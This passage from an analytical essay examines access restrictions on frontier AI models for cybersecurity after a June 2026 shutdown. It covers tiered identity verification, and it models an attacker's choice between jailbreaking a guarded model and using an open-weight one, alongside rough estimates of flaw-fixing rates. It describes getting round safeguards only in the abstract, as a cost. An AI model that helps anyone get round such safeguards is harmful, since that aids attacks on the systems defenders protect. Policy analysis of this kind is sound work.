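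It would turn away some kinds of defenders more often than others. A bank can assign someone to handle an application, but a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software may have no employer to vouch for them and may live in an ineligible country. The exemption of 26 June covered organisations in the United States. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more partners at home and abroad, and at the launch it had promised a programme to which security organisations could apply. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

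OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office.

The shutdown is an argument for knowing more about users. Anthropic had to cut off both American hospitals and foreign spies because it couldn't tell them apart. With verified accounts, it could have kept serving its American customers. But verified accounts would also have made it easier for the government to shut out every foreign defender for as long as it liked, and users would have had to hand over identity documents for a tool that many use only to correct their own code.

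A workable compromise might be to verify users' identity only when the stakes are high. Anyone could ask a model to repair code, verified users could ask for proofs of concept, and only vetted organisations could get help with complete attacks. Tallam and Miller similarly propose that agents ask for approval, with stronger checks for riskier actions. Anyone could still make the request that Amazon's researchers made, so developers who adopted this scheme would have to accept that risk.

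### The attacker's other option

All these measures apply to models that run on a developer's own servers. An attacker who finds the measures too troublesome can switch to an open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that such models were six to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cybersecurity.

This limits how expensive a filter can make an attack. If J is the cost of getting help from a guarded model by jailbreaking it, and W the cost of getting equally good help from an open-weight one, the attacker pays

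the smaller of J and W.

While no open-weight model can do the attacker's job, W is effectively infinite and every improvement to the filter helps. Once an open-weight model can do the job for, say, $2,000 of rented computing, raising the cost of a jailbreak from $5,000 to $50,000 makes no difference to this attacker. Open-weight models become good enough for mass fraud early, because even a modest model can write a convincing email, and good enough to find new flaws in well-tested software later.

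So a cybersecurity filter mostly protects the developer's lead. If the gap stays at six to seven months, open-weight models should match Fable 5's launch-day abilities between early December 2026 and early January 2027. Moussouris had expected foreign and open-weight systems to catch up "within months". US export controls can't reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The controls may even make these models more popular, since the Congressional Research Service mentions reports that the shutdown renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology.

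Half a year is still useful if defenders can work during it. Google's estimate for Android was that a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average before somebody finds and fixes it. At that pace, the share of today's flaws that would be gone after six and a half months is

1 − e^(−0.54/2.5) ≈ 19%.

If defenders with better models could halve the average lifetime, the share would rise to about 35%. These figures are rough, because programmers keep adding new flaws and many users install fixes late. But they show the drawback of a filter so strict that defenders can't use the model either. Attackers still get an equivalent model after the same six and a half months, and more of the old flaws remain for them to find.
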